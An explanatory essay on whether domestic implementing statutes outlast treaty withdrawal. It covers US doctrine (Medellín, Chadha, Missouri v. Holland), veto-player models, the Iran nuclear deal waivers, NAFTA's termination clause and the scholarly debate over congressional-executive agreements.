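# Do domestic implementing laws outlast treaty withdrawal? Arms control, export controls and AI rules

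## How a treaty becomes domestic law, and what withdrawal leaves behind

A treaty is an agreement between states. It often has no force in a country's own courts until the legislature passes a law to carry it out, called an implementing statute. In many countries the executive (the president, or the prime minister and cabinet, and the agencies under them) can withdraw from a treaty without a vote, but only the legislature can repeal a statute. So a country can leave a treaty and still have the statute on its books. Anyone who wants limits on weapons, exports or artificial intelligence to last has reason to ask whether the remaining statute is useful.

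If the president withdrew the United States from the treaty that bans chemical weapons, an American chemical company would probably face the same legal limits as before. Congress passed a statute to carry out that treaty in 1998, and according to *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service study, a president's withdrawal would likely not repeal such a statute by itself. Whether the limits last depends on where the company's legal duty comes from, and on what officials do with the statute once no other country can hold them to the treaty.

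### Why some treaties need a statute

In American law, some treaty provisions are self-executing, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2008) defined in *Medellín v. Texas* as having "automatic domestic effect as federal law upon ratification". A non-self-executing provision still binds the United States towards other countries, but judges generally cannot enforce it until Congress legislates. According to Mulligan (2023) in *International Law and Agreements*, judges tell the two apart by reading the text for signs of what the parties intended and by following any condition about self-execution that the Senate attached when it consented to the treaty.

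Some subjects probably require legislation from Congress, whatever the treaty's wording. Lower courts have reasoned that a treaty alone cannot authorize public spending, raise revenue or create criminal liability, because the Constitution gives those powers to Congress. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this directly. If the lower courts are right, a treaty banning a weapon is not enough to imprison an American for making one. That requires a statute, which can remain in force after the United States withdraws from the treaty.

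In Britain and Canada, a ratified treaty changes domestic law only if the legislature passes a law to implement it. *International Law in National Legal Systems* (Verdier and Versteeg, 2015) calls such countries dualist, and calls a country monist if its treaties take direct effect on ratification. *Canada's Approach to the Treaty-Making Process* (Barnett, 2021) gives France as an example of monism, since a treaty is in principle enforceable in French law once the French Parliament approves its ratification.

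The British rule follows from ministers' power to make treaties, as the UK Supreme Court explained in 2017 in *Miller*, the case about whether ministers could begin leaving the European Union without an Act of Parliament. Ministers make and unmake treaties under the royal prerogative, the remaining Crown powers that they now exercise, and they generally need no legislation to do so. But they may not change domestic law without Parliament. Both rules can hold only if a treaty does not itself change domestic law; otherwise a minister could legislate by signing an agreement with a foreign government. *Miller Supreme Court Case Summary* (Craig 2017) starts from the same two rules. They also apply to withdrawal, so ministers cannot remove domestic law by leaving a treaty.

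Canada inherited this arrangement and takes the steps in a fixed order. Under the Government of Canada's *Policy on Tabling of Treaties in Parliament*, when a treaty needs a new statute, ministers seek authority to commit the country only after Parliament has adopted that statute. Parliament can refuse. Barnett recounts that in 1988 the Senate blocked the bill for a free trade agreement with the United States, which led to an election. Often, though, Canada passes no new law. Officials review the existing law and decide that it already satisfies the treaty, and the government ratifies. This has been the traditional view of many human rights treaties and of agreements that protect foreign investment. Withdrawing from one of these treaties leaves no implementing statute to repeal, and the older laws stay in force because they don't depend on the treaty.

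What survives withdrawal also depends on how the implementing statute is drafted. Many statutes write the treaty's rules out as domestic rules, which remain in the statute after withdrawal. Britain's European Communities Act 1972 went further and gave force to whatever law the European institutions made, for as long as Britain belonged to the European treaties. The UK Supreme Court borrowed the phrase "conduit pipe" to describe the Act. A statute of this kind stops bringing in treaty law on withdrawal, even if none of its text is repealed.

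### How a state gives notice

In the example, the exit takes effect on Monday, but the announcement normally comes well before. Most modern treaties contain a withdrawal clause, and many of those clauses require advance notice. The North Atlantic Treaty lets a member leave NATO one year after giving notice, as the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, no party could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and the notice then took another year to take effect. President Trump announced an American exit in June 2017, but the earliest it could happen was 4 November 2020.

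A state may still leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause if every other party consents. It may also leave if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the text implies a right to it, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties, then requires twelve months' notice. A serious breach by another party can also allow a state to leave. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but Mulligan notes that American courts and the executive treat much of it as customary international law.

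Other countries treat a head of state's withdrawal notice as valid if it follows the treaty's withdrawal clause, even if lawyers at home dispute the leader's authority to send it, as they do in the United States. The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. Congress or the Senate normally took part in withdrawals in the nineteenth century. Presidents came to act alone during the twentieth, and courts have so far declined to decide whether they may.

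Congress has tried to slow treaty withdrawals, with little success. In 2019 it required the executive branch to give it 120 days' notice before leaving the Treaty on Open Skies, under which members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump notified the other parties of the US withdrawal in 2020 without observing that period, and Justice Department lawyers called the requirement unconstitutional.

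Verdier and Versteeg's *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal* draws on data for 101 countries. In many of them, not only the United States, it describes both treaty-making and withdrawal as traditionally the executive's job, though parliaments have gained a larger role in treaty-making. Withdrawals are also not rare now. According to Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, the Trump administration withdrew from more than 60 international agreements and organisations on 7 January 2026, including the UN's framework convention on climate change.

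A country remains bound by the treaty until the notice period ends, so its legislature has some months to decide whether to keep, amend or repeal the implementing statute.

### Obligation, statute and conduct

It helps to distinguish what a country owes other countries, what its own statutes require, and what its officials and companies do. These can differ even when no country has withdrawn from a treaty.

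In *Medellín*, the United States had an obligation under international law that state courts did not have to carry out. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, found that the United States had failed to inform 51 Mexican nationals of their rights to consular help after arrest, and that it owed them a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum calling on state courts to give effect to the judgment, but the Texas courts refused. Nobody disputed that the United States owed the review under international law. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless sided with Texas, because Congress had passed no statute making such judgments enforceable and the president's memorandum could not substitute for one.

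In March 2005 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the protocol that had let the international court hear the case. Three years later the Supreme Court still treated the international court's judgment as an obligation, so in this case, at least, withdrawal did not cancel an obligation the country already had.

When a president withdraws from a treaty but the implementing statute stays in force, the domestic law outlasts the international obligation. A government's conduct may or may not follow that law, and it can also match a promise that no law compels. The Obama administration treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a nonbinding political commitment, yet it lifted sanctions as promised. The Trump administration was still issuing the necessary waivers in January 2018, while it threatened to leave the deal.

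A treaty binds the state, but a criminal statute mostly binds people and companies. After a state withdraws from a treaty, the statute can therefore still prohibit a chemical company from doing something while leaving it unclear whether the government itself may now do it.

### Four ways a statute can fail

After an exit, a statute can fail to preserve compliance by any of these routes:

- The legislature can repeal it. In the United States repeal has to pass through the same process as a new law, and the number of people who must agree (political scientists call them veto players) is the main theoretical reason to expect statutes to last.
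- The statute may contain a self-terminating clause, which ends it, or parts of it, when the treaty ends for that country. American statutes for several bilateral trade agreements have one.
- The statute may lose its constitutional basis. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a valid treaty, after two lower courts had struck down similar laws from before the treaty; without the treaty, a law of that kind might have nothing to stand on.
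- The executive can stop applying it. Non-application means that the statute stays in force while officials suspend it, narrow it or decline to enforce it.

Some American trade statutes let the president repeal certain provisions once the agreement ends but leave repeal of the rest to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from Free Trade Agreements* (2016). The president may also be able to rescind or limit the regulations, orders and practices that carried out the agreement, though someone may challenge that in court.

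Repeal, self-termination and an adverse court ruling all leave a public record. Not applying a statute may leave none, so counting the statutes still in force would overstate how much compliance survives. British law limits non-application, at least in principle. Ministers may not use the prerogative to empty a statute of content. The UK Supreme Court cited a 1977 case in which ministers could not revoke Laker Airways' designation under an aviation treaty, because that would have made the airline's statutory licence useless. The statute therefore limited what ministers could do under the treaty itself.

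### Duties and powers

How easily officials can stop applying a statute depends a great deal on its verbs. Here are two invented clauses:

- "The Secretary shall refuse a licence to export any chemical on the control list."
- "The Secretary may refuse a licence to export any chemical on the control list."

The clause with "shall" requires the executive to act, while the clause with "may" lets it choose. While the government supports the treaty, the two look the same from outside because the Secretary refuses every application under either. Once the president withdraws from the treaty, the Secretary can immediately approve every application under "may" without breaking or amending the law, but under "shall" each approval is unlawful until the legislature changes the clause.

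A duty can still leave officials discretion. If the Secretary also decides which chemicals are on the list, removing one has the same effect as approving its export. A clause that bans companies from making a chemical takes effect without any official acting, but enforcing it requires a prosecutor willing to bring a case.

The Iran sanctions statutes gave the president the power to waive certain sanctions for between 120 days and a year, depending on the statute, according to the Congressional Research Service. American performance of that part of the deal therefore depended on the president repeatedly renewing the waivers, and a president could end it by letting them lapse.

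### What would count as success

A treaty like the chemical weapons ban forbids certain conduct, requires states to report and accept inspections, and gives each member a promise from all the others. After a state withdraws, a domestic statute can keep the prohibition in force and make companies continue reporting to their own government. But the statute cannot bind other countries, and the departing state no longer owes the other members inspections or declarations.

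The value of the domestic law that remains after withdrawal depends on what the treaty was for. If the aim was to keep poison gas out of private hands, a domestic ban that police enforce preserves most of the benefit. Much less remains if the aim was to reassure rival governments, because they can no longer check compliance and have only the text of the law to rely on.

So a statute succeeds to the extent that conduct the treaty required continues after the exit, and continues because of the statute. The second condition is harder to establish, since most chemical companies have no wish to make nerve agents and would refrain even without a law. The property that matters is lock-in, the degree to which a rule keeps governing conduct after those in power stop wanting it. A case tests lock-in only if somebody in power did stop wanting the rule. A government that leaves a treaty because it resents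 the inspections may be content to keep the ban, and the ban's survival would then be little evidence of the statute's strength.

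## Why a statute should in theory be harder to undo than a treaty

In theory, putting a treaty's rules into a statute makes them harder to undo, mainly because an American president can usually withdraw from the treaty unilaterally but needs Congress to repeal the statute.

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) compared countries by their veto players, the people or bodies that must agree before policy can change. In his theory, policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and when their views are further apart. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, gave the European Union as an example. Its governments had long decided by unanimity, so any one of them could block a law. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced majority voting, and within five years the governments had dealt with hundreds of new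 laws and completed the single market.

The theory gives much less reason to expect a statute to survive treaty withdrawal in Britain or Canada. Tsebelis counts only one veto player in a Westminster system, where a single party controls both the cabinet and the parliamentary majority. Ministers who leave a treaty can usually have the statute repealed too, as Canada's ministers did with its Kyoto climate statute.

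A bare majority of each chamber of Congress is often not enough to repeal a statute. Krehbiel, in *Pivotal Politics*, argued that the vote that matters is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto. A filibuster lets senators hold up a bill until sixty of the hundred vote to end debate, and overriding a president's veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Hathaway (2008), in *Treaties' End*, showed that the sixtieth vote can be far from the middle, using a common measure of senators' voting records that runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In the Congress of 2005 to 2007, conservatives needed a senator who scored 0.103 to reach fifty-one votes and one who scored −0.264 to reach sixty.

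### A statute on a scale from 0 to 10

Suppose that policy on some weapon is scored from 0, meaning no limits, to 10, meaning full compliance with a treaty the president has just left. The president wants 1. The median member of the House wants 4, with half the chamber wanting stricter limits and half looser. If the senators are ranked from the one who wants the loosest limits to the one who wants the strictest, the sixtieth wants 7, and no bill to loosen the law can get through the Senate without that senator. Everyone prefers results closer to their own number.

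Suppose the statute is set at 6. The president and the House would both like to lower it, but the sixtieth senator wants 7, so that senator and the forty further up the scale would block any cut. Those senators can't raise it to 7 either, because the House and the president would refuse. The law therefore stays at 6. If the limits had existed only in the treaty, the president alone could have moved policy to 1.

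In Krehbiel's model, which Magazinnik sets out in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, the median legislator proposes a bill, the sixtieth senator decides whether to let it past a filibuster, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can then try to override a veto. A statute at 8 is easier to move. The sixtieth senator likes 6 and 8 equally and will accept anything in between. If the House median makes the proposal, it will be 6 (strictly, slightly above 6, so that the senator prefers it to 8), and the Senate will accept it. If the sixtieth senator had written the bill, it would have been at 7, and the House and the president would have accepted that over 8.

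With the House median writing the bill, other starting points work out like this:

| Statute starts at | Sixtieth senator would accept | Statute ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 8 | 6 |
| 7 | only 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 6 to 8 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 to 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 to 10 | 4 |

The statute that requires full compliance ends up weaker than the one that started at 6. A law much stricter than the sixtieth senator wants gives that senator a reason to compromise, and the House can weaken it substantially. Magazinnik concludes more generally that moderate policies are hard to move, while extreme ones can change a lot. A drafter who wants limits to last should therefore probably aim near the likely sixtieth vote rather than for the strictest law that today's majority will pass, although it is hard to predict who will hold that vote in ten years.

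If the statute instead lets the executive choose any level from 3 to 6, the president can lower policy to 3 without a vote in Congress. The median House member would like to raise it back to 4 and the sixtieth senator would support that, but the president can veto the bill, and an override takes two thirds of each chamber. The difficulty of passing a law, which protected the limits when the statute fixed them at 6, now protects the president's cut. American export-control law gives officials a good deal of this kind of discretion.

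Tsebelis argues that where many veto players must agree on a new law, courts and agencies have more room to reinterpret the old one, because nobody can assemble the votes to overrule them. This is probably the most serious weakness in the case for statutes, because the same obstacles that make a statute hard to repeal also make a loose reading of it hard to correct.

Counting veto players can also overstate how well a law is protected. In the example, the House median stands between the president and the sixtieth senator, so the House adds no protection. Every law that is stuck with all three players would also be stuck with only the president and that senator. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". The protection therefore depends on one senator and on the filibuster, which Congress has already set aside for some trade agreements through a fast-track procedure. The model also treats politics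 as a single line from loose to strict, and leaves out parties, interest groups and side deals. In practice, a senator who wants a policy at 7 on that line might accept 3 in exchange for a naval base.

### Hathaway's case for ordinary legislation

The United States can join an international agreement by treaty, which needs two thirds of the Senate, or by ordinary statute, which needs a majority of each chamber. Lawyers call the second kind a congressional-executive agreement, and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) is an example.

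When a president ends a self-executing treaty, its force in domestic law ends too, but ending an agreement that rests on a statute leaves the statute in place, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that repealing a law takes the same steps as making one. If that statute requires the government to meet an environmental standard, for example, or to refrain from taxing certain income twice, the president must comply until Congress changes the law. Earlier scholars had tended to think the treaty was the firmer promise because two thirds of the Senate is so hard to get, but Hathaway replied that they had looked only at how a country enters an agreement.

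In *Reflections on Treaties' End* (2008), David Golove, a law professor who broadly favours such agreements, accepted that a House that has voted for an agreement is more likely to fund it later, and that it helps to approve and implement an agreement in one statute. But he and a co-author rejected the argument about withdrawal in a second post, Opinio Juris' *Do Congressional-Executive Agreements Establish More Reliable Commitments Than Treaties?* (2008). They pointed out that Congress has seldom written the substance of these agreements into domestic law. More often it has only authorised or approved the deal, which leaves nothing to enforce once the deal is gone. They added that even a substantive statute would normally lapse along with its purpose, and asked whether anyone expected NAFTA's dispute panels to keep sitting after a president had left NAFTA.

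The dispute panels are a good example for Golove and his co-author, since a panel needs the other countries to take part, while a ban on making a chemical does not. They seem more convincing when they say that Hathaway's argument is not really about the type of agreement. Congress can also pass a substantive statute alongside a treaty, and that statute would have the same protection.

Making an international agreement by statute does little to protect the agreement itself. Bradley (2018), in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements*, argued that anyone who accepts a president's power to withdraw from treaties unilaterally has no good reason to deny the same power over congressional-executive agreements. These agreements usually contain withdrawal clauses similar to those in treaties, and Congress's own trade laws appear to assume that presidents may use them.

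Some statistical evidence also goes against Hathaway. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko followed 7,966 American agreements listed as in force between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko's model gave a typical agreement a 15% chance of breaking down during those years if it was a treaty and a 50% chance if it was an executive agreement. Executive agreements here include both congressional-executive agreements and those that presidents make alone, which the data do not separate. Earlier studies put the second kind at about 5 or 6% of the total. To allow for them, Nyarko dropped the shortest-lived tenth of executive agreements, and treaties still lasted longer.

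Nyarko's explanation is that a two-thirds vote is hard to win, so presidents seek one for promises they mean to keep. The gap was only slightly wider when the president had little support in the Senate, which Nyarko treats as preliminary support for the idea. If this explanation is right, treaties last because of the promises presidents choose to put in them, and turning a given agreement into a treaty might not make it last much longer. More importantly, the study measured how long the international agreement stayed in force, and a domestic statute can remain in force after the agreement ends. The result therefore counts against Hathaway's claim that the agreements are more dependable, but it has little bearing on whether the statutes are.

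### Koh on absorbed obligations

Harold Koh, a Yale law professor and former legal adviser to the State Department, explains differently why commitments last. *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997) describes how governments, courts, companies and campaigners argue repeatedly over what a rule requires, until the answers settle into statutes, agency procedures and court rulings. After this process, which Koh calls internalisation, officials comply out of routine, and stopping them takes effort. Koh later applied the idea to the first Trump administration. On this view, a hostile president has to fight civil servants, judges, states and members of Congress over one rule after another, and may run out of time or interest.

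Internalisation has done little to prevent formal exits. Koh (2018), in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, lists at least ten withdrawals that the Trump administration had announced since 2017, from the Paris Agreement to the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Koh argues that the Constitution requires as much approval from Congress to leave an agreement as it took to join. Courts have not adopted this "mirror principle" so far, but if they did, the veto players who protect a statute would protect many agreements too.

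Koh's theory is mainly about conduct, though, so an exit does not refute it. The theory is hard to refute at all, because continued compliance can be taken as evidence that a rule was internalised, and any breach as evidence that it was not. A fair test would have to measure how far a rule had entered domestic law and routine before the hostile president took office. It seems reasonable to expect the theory to hold better where thousands of officials and companies apply a rule every week than where one person in the White House makes the decision.

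### Firms, agencies and courts

Political scientists who study domestic policy have looked more closely at how laws acquire defenders. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) describes policy feedback, in which a law changes what people invest in and which groups organise, and those changes affect whether the law survives. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows several American reforms after their enactment. Airline deregulation, which Congress passed in 1978, lasted. Airlines rebuilt their routes around competition, new carriers entered, and Congress abolished the agency that had approved fares. The tax reform of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but later Congresses restored a lot of them. Few businesses had reorganised around the simpler tax code, and many wanted their old advantages back. Both laws had passed with wide support, so initial support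 doesn't explain the difference.

Policy feedback should help rules that are expensive to adopt and cheap to keep, and work against bans on lucrative exports. A chemical company that has already paid to set up record-keeping and train its staff saves only the running costs if Congress repeals the rules, and it may end up worse off if repeal lets in a competitor that never had to pay for the setup. But a company that a statute stops from selling a profitable product loses money every year the statute lasts, which gives it a reason to keep lobbying against it.

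An agency with its own staff and budget can also help a statute last. Its officials know the rules, answer questions from Congress and have careers tied to the programme. But they work for the president, who appoints the agency's leaders and can propose cutting its budget, so the agency protects the statute better from a president's neglect than from a deliberate effort to weaken it.

Courts are more independent, but they can act only if someone is able to sue. Koh points to *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state sue the federal environmental agency over damage to its coast from climate change, and argues that landowners on a shrinking coastline could bring similar cases. Congress often prefers not to let private parties sue. It provided no private enforcement for NAFTA or the World Trade Organization agreements, according to Opinio Juris. A statute that gives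 injured people a right to sue does not depend on the executive to start every case, so whether a law includes that right greatly affects how it would fare under an unwilling president.

### Binding a later legislature

A legislature with enough votes can still repeal almost anything, because the usual rule in Britain and the United States is that one legislature cannot bind the next. Hathaway accepts that this limits even her strongest safeguard, a statute forbidding the president to leave an agreement, since a later statute could always lift the ban. A statute can therefore restrain a president whom Congress does not support, but it offers little protection when the president and Congress agree.

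In *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule challenged the rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors. They argued that nothing in the Constitution stops Congress from passing a law that only a supermajority, such as two-thirds, can repeal. Legislatures already bind their successors when they borrow money for thirty years or sell public land, they said, and nobody thinks those acts are void. They saw entrenchment as a useful way to make a promise believable.

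John C. Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that the Constitution gives every Congress the same lawmaking power, so an earlier Congress cannot take away part of a later one's. They also objected that a majority about to lose an election could keep governing after voters removed it. The comparison with debt is weaker than it looks, because a later Congress may still change course if it accepts the consequences. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, also in 2003, took a middle position. They would let a rule require a supermajority for repeal only if a supermajority had enacted it, as happens with constitutional amendments.

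American courts have not adopted Posner and Vermeule's view, and a drafter would be unwise to rely on it. The closest thing to entrenchment for most federal statutes is the filibuster, which a Senate majority can change. A government can also make repeal expensive without forbidding it, for instance by signing contracts that entitle companies to damages if the rules change.

### When inaction ends compliance

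The argument so far has assumed that the country goes on complying if Congress does nothing. Whether it does depends on the reversion point, the rule that applies when no new law passes. For the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, that rule did not keep the United States in compliance.

Congress had written sanctions on Iran into several statutes before the deal and did not repeal them afterwards, so relief lasted only as long as the president kept renewing the waivers. On the scale from 0 to 10, the statutes set policy near 0, and each waiver raised it temporarily. The obstacles that make a statute hard to repeal protected the sanctions.

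Permanent relief would have required a new law, which did not have the votes to pass. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution against the deal, and only the sixty-vote rule stopped it from going forward. The filibuster therefore kept the president's waivers in place but gave them no firmer legal basis. In May 2018 President Trump left the deal and restored the sanctions without a vote in Congress. A few days earlier, the Congressional Research Service had noted that a president acting alone could reimpose some of them, even if doing so broke international law.

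This fits poorly with Koh's theory, at least in its simple form. By 2015, the duty established in American statutes and agency routine was to sanction Iran, so officials who followed established law would have worked against the agreement.

According to *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022), nonbinding commitments like the Iran deal increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. Part of their appeal is that a president can make one without changing any statute. If existing law conflicts with the commitment, the next president can end compliance by applying that law again.

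A ban on making a weapon has a better reversion point, since it stays in force when Congress is deadlocked. But American agencies generally need new appropriations each year, so a ban can outlast the budget for its inspectors. Tsebelis mentions an alternative rule under which last year's spending continues if the legislature passes no new budget. Anyone judging a statute's durability should therefore check what happens to the prohibition, the exemptions and the funding if Congress passes nothing.

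### Complying alone

Golove and his co-author objected to Hathaway that even a statute that lasts may disadvantage the country that keeps it. They argued that states sign treaties, rather than simply passing matching laws, because each wants the other to be bound. Once a president withdraws, the former partners will see the United States as unreliable even if Congress keeps the statute, because the country is now complying voluntarily and can repeal the law without breaking a promise. According to Opinio Juris, they doubted that either branch would ever want a statute that required compliance without an agreement. They thought it would be simpler to require Congress's consent before the president could withdraw.

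The objection also exposes a gap in the worked example, which assumed that everybody's preferences stayed the same after the exit. The sixtieth senator may have wanted 7 because other countries had accepted the same limits, and might want only 3 if those countries were no longer bound. A statute at 6 would then fall to 4, because all three players would prefer 4 to 6 and the House median would have no reason to go lower. For some treaties, withdrawal therefore removes the votes that were supposed to protect the statute.

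Some bans, such as one that keeps poison gas out of private hands, are arguably worth having whatever other countries do. The same goes for human rights protections, Hathaway's example, because the people who benefit are at home. She also notes that Congress could cut tariffs on another country's goods by statute, without an agreement, but exporters who had hoped for lower tariffs abroad would get nothing in return.

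Limits on a country's own missiles are much harder to defend without matching limits on a rival. Legislators probably voted for them in return for limits on the rival's missiles, which no longer bind the rival after a withdrawal from a two-country treaty.

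## What withdrawal does to an American implementing statute in law

When a president withdraws the United States from a treaty, the statute that implements it very probably stays in force unless Congress wrote it to end with the treaty. The main doubt is about statutes that Congress had the power to pass only because the treaty existed. Few laws on weapons or exports depend on a treaty in this way. The argument over such statutes reached the Supreme Court in a chemical weapons case, but the Court declined to rule on it.

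### Why leaving a treaty repeals nothing

*INS v. Chadha* (1983) was an immigration case. Officials had decided not to deport Jagdish Chadha, whose student visa had expired, but a statute let either chamber of Congress overrule them, and the House did so by its own resolution. The Supreme Court struck down that provision because the House had in effect changed the law alone, when the Constitution requires both chambers to pass a measure and present it to the president. The Court added that "repeal of statutes, no less than enactment," must follow that procedure.

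Fifteen years later, in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Court applied the rule to a president. The Line Item Veto Act had allowed the president to cancel particular spending items and tax breaks within five days of signing a bill. The Court treated those cancellations as partial repeals and struck down the Act because nothing in the Constitution authorizes a president "to enact, to amend, or to repeal statutes". It did so even though Congress had granted the power by law, and a president who leaves a treaty usually has no such grant.

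Neither case involved a withdrawal, so the Congressional Research Service says only that an exit would likely leave the statute in place. Justice Department lawyers took a similar view in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority to Withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement* (2018). They told the White House that the president could leave NAFTA without asking Congress, but that leaving "will not necessarily suspend the operation of any domestic implementing legislation", because that depends on the legislation's terms.

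John Yoo argued inside the Justice Department in 2001 that presidents may end treaties alone. He later wrote with Julian Ku that a president who does so still cannot repeal the implementing legislation. People who disagree sharply about who may end a treaty therefore agree that the president cannot repeal the statute, and the question is about as settled as it can be without a court ruling.

The Office of Legal Counsel derives the president's power to end a treaty partly from the constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". That duty still applies to the statute Congress passed to implement the treaty, so on the executive's own reasoning, the president must keep carrying out the statute after withdrawal.

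### Three ways to draft for withdrawal

What happens to a particular statute depends mostly on what its drafters wrote about withdrawal. American statutes follow three main patterns:

| Drafting | Example | Wording | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of withdrawal | Chemical weapons ban | "it shall be unlawful for any person knowingly" to make or keep one | The ban continues |
| Ends with the treaty | Extradition procedures | in force "only during the existence of any treaty of extradition" with the country | The procedures stop applying to that country |
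| Delays the effect | Import duties under the Trade Act of 1974 | "shall remain in effect" for one year | The duties last another year, with exceptions |

A statute that doesn't mention treaty withdrawal will probably survive it, but its meaning may still depend on the treaty. Federal law offers several kinds of visa to NATO officials and their families, and simplifies some purchasing and export rules for NATO members. According to the Congressional Research Service, all of these laws would remain in effect if a president withdrew the United States from NATO, though it's uncertain who could still use the visas or the simplified rules. A ban that spells out the forbidden conduct in full avoids this problem. A drafter could also state that the ban continues after any withdrawal, which would answer in advance the argument that Congress meant it to lapse along with its purpose.

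Acts that implement trade agreements often end when the agreement does, because Congress lowered American tariffs in return for lower tariffs abroad. The acts for the agreements with Australia (2004) and South Korea (2011) cease to have effect on the day their agreement terminates. The NAFTA Implementation Act of 1993 was less clear, and lawyers disagreed about it when President Trump threatened to leave. Under section 109(b), several core provisions "shall cease to have effect" for a country during any period in which it "ceases to be a NAFTA country". The act defined a NAFTA country as Canada or Mexico, for as long as the agreement was in force for that country and the United States applied the agreement to it.

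Public Citizen's *Memo* took the clause to mean that an American exit would cancel Congress's approval of NAFTA and end five key provisions. The Congressional Research Service's *The President's Authority to Withdraw the United States from the North American Free Trade Agreement* (2019) instead read the clause as covering a Canadian or Mexican exit while the United States stayed in. It relied on the legislative history and on the principle that courts should avoid readings that raise constitutional doubts. Letting a president end parts of a statute by withdrawing would look rather like the cancellations in *Clinton*.

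The constitutional worry about a self-terminating clause seems overstated, because the Supreme Court has long let Congress make a law's effect depend on a later event. Such a clause carries out a decision that Congress made, whereas the Line Item Veto Act let a president reject one. The point is arguable only because the president chooses whether the event happens. Public Citizen's reading also fits the definition better, since the United States would no longer be applying the agreement to anyone after it withdrew. No court had to decide between the readings, because a successor agreement replaced NAFTA in 2020 and Congress repealed the old act.

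The one-year delay in the Trade Act gives importers time to adjust, but the president can restore the earlier duties by proclamation before the year is up. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Trade Act also gives the executive broad authority to suspend individual trade concessions. An importer could therefore lose many of the implementing act's benefits even though the act remains in force.

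### When the treaty supplied the power to legislate

Congress can legislate only under powers the Constitution gives it, such as the power over commerce between the states and with foreign countries. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because it went beyond those powers. Subjects outside those powers normally belong to the states.

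Under *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a treaty can extend Congress's power to legislate. The United States had made a treaty on migratory birds in 1916 with Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed a statute in 1918 to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop Ray Holland, a federal game warden, from enforcing the statute. The Supreme Court upheld it in an opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes.

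*Missouri v. Holland's Second Holding* (Vázquez, 2008) separates two claims in Justice Holmes's opinion in that case. The first is that a treaty may deal with subjects outside Congress's own powers. The second is that Congress may then pass a statute to carry out the treaty, because the Constitution lets it make laws "necessary and proper" for executing federal powers. Holmes wrote mostly about the treaty and gave the statute a single sentence.

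Rosenkranz (2005), in *Executing the Treaty Power*, argued that that sentence was wrong and that the Court should overrule the case. The Constitution grants a power "to make treaties". Rosenkranz read this as letting Congress pass laws that help make treaties, such as by funding negotiations, but giving it no new power to carry them out afterwards. Rosenkranz also asked what would happen to a statute like the bird law once its treaty ended, and found two possible answers.

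Suppose a president's withdrawal from the bird treaty has taken effect, and that Congress has no power over birds without the treaty. If the statute survives, a hunter in Missouri can still go to prison under a law that Congress could no longer pass. The federal government could then gain permanent power over almost any subject by joining a treaty, passing a statute and withdrawing from the treaty.

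If withdrawal instead makes the statute unconstitutional, the president can end an act of Congress by giving notice of withdrawal, which is hard to reconcile with *Clinton*. A foreign government could also end an act of Congress by leaving a bilateral treaty with the United States.

Rosenkranz finds both results unacceptable and uses them to argue against *Holland*. If treaties never enlarge Congress's powers, the problem cannot arise. However, no federal rule on subjects outside Congress's own powers would then outlast withdrawal. Rosenkranz accepts that the president and two thirds of the Senate could put a rule about birds into a self-executing treaty, but such a treaty stops being domestic law when the country leaves it.

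### How *Holland*'s defenders reply

Vázquez's main argument is based on why the Constitution was adopted. Under the Articles of Confederation, which came before it, American states broke treaties and the central government could not stop them. Britain cited such breaches when it refused to give up forts on the northern frontier. People who had lived through this, he argues, would hardly have let the president and Senate make a treaty that only the states could carry out.

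Vázquez also thinks Rosenkranz's reading of the text proves too much, because by the same logic the power to make laws about commerce would let Congress pay for hearings on commerce but not pass further laws to make its commerce laws work.

A comparison with war bears more directly on withdrawal. Rosenkranz had objected that no other presidential act expands what Congress may do. Vázquez answered that war does too, and cited *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948). There the Supreme Court upheld a 1947 federal rent-control law, passed after the fighting was over, because the war had helped cause the housing shortage. The effects of a modern war may last for many years, so the justices also warned that Congress could not rely on the war power indefinitely.

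If ending a treaty affects a statute the way ending a war can, the statute can lose its constitutional basis without being repealed. In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), a dispute about emergency rent control in Washington, Holmes similarly wrote that a law whose validity depends on an emergency may cease to operate when the emergency ends. By this reasoning, the Migratory Bird Treaty Act would remain on the books, but a court would decline to apply it because the facts had changed. The president would have changed those facts by withdrawing from the treaty, but presidents also change the relevant facts when they end a war.

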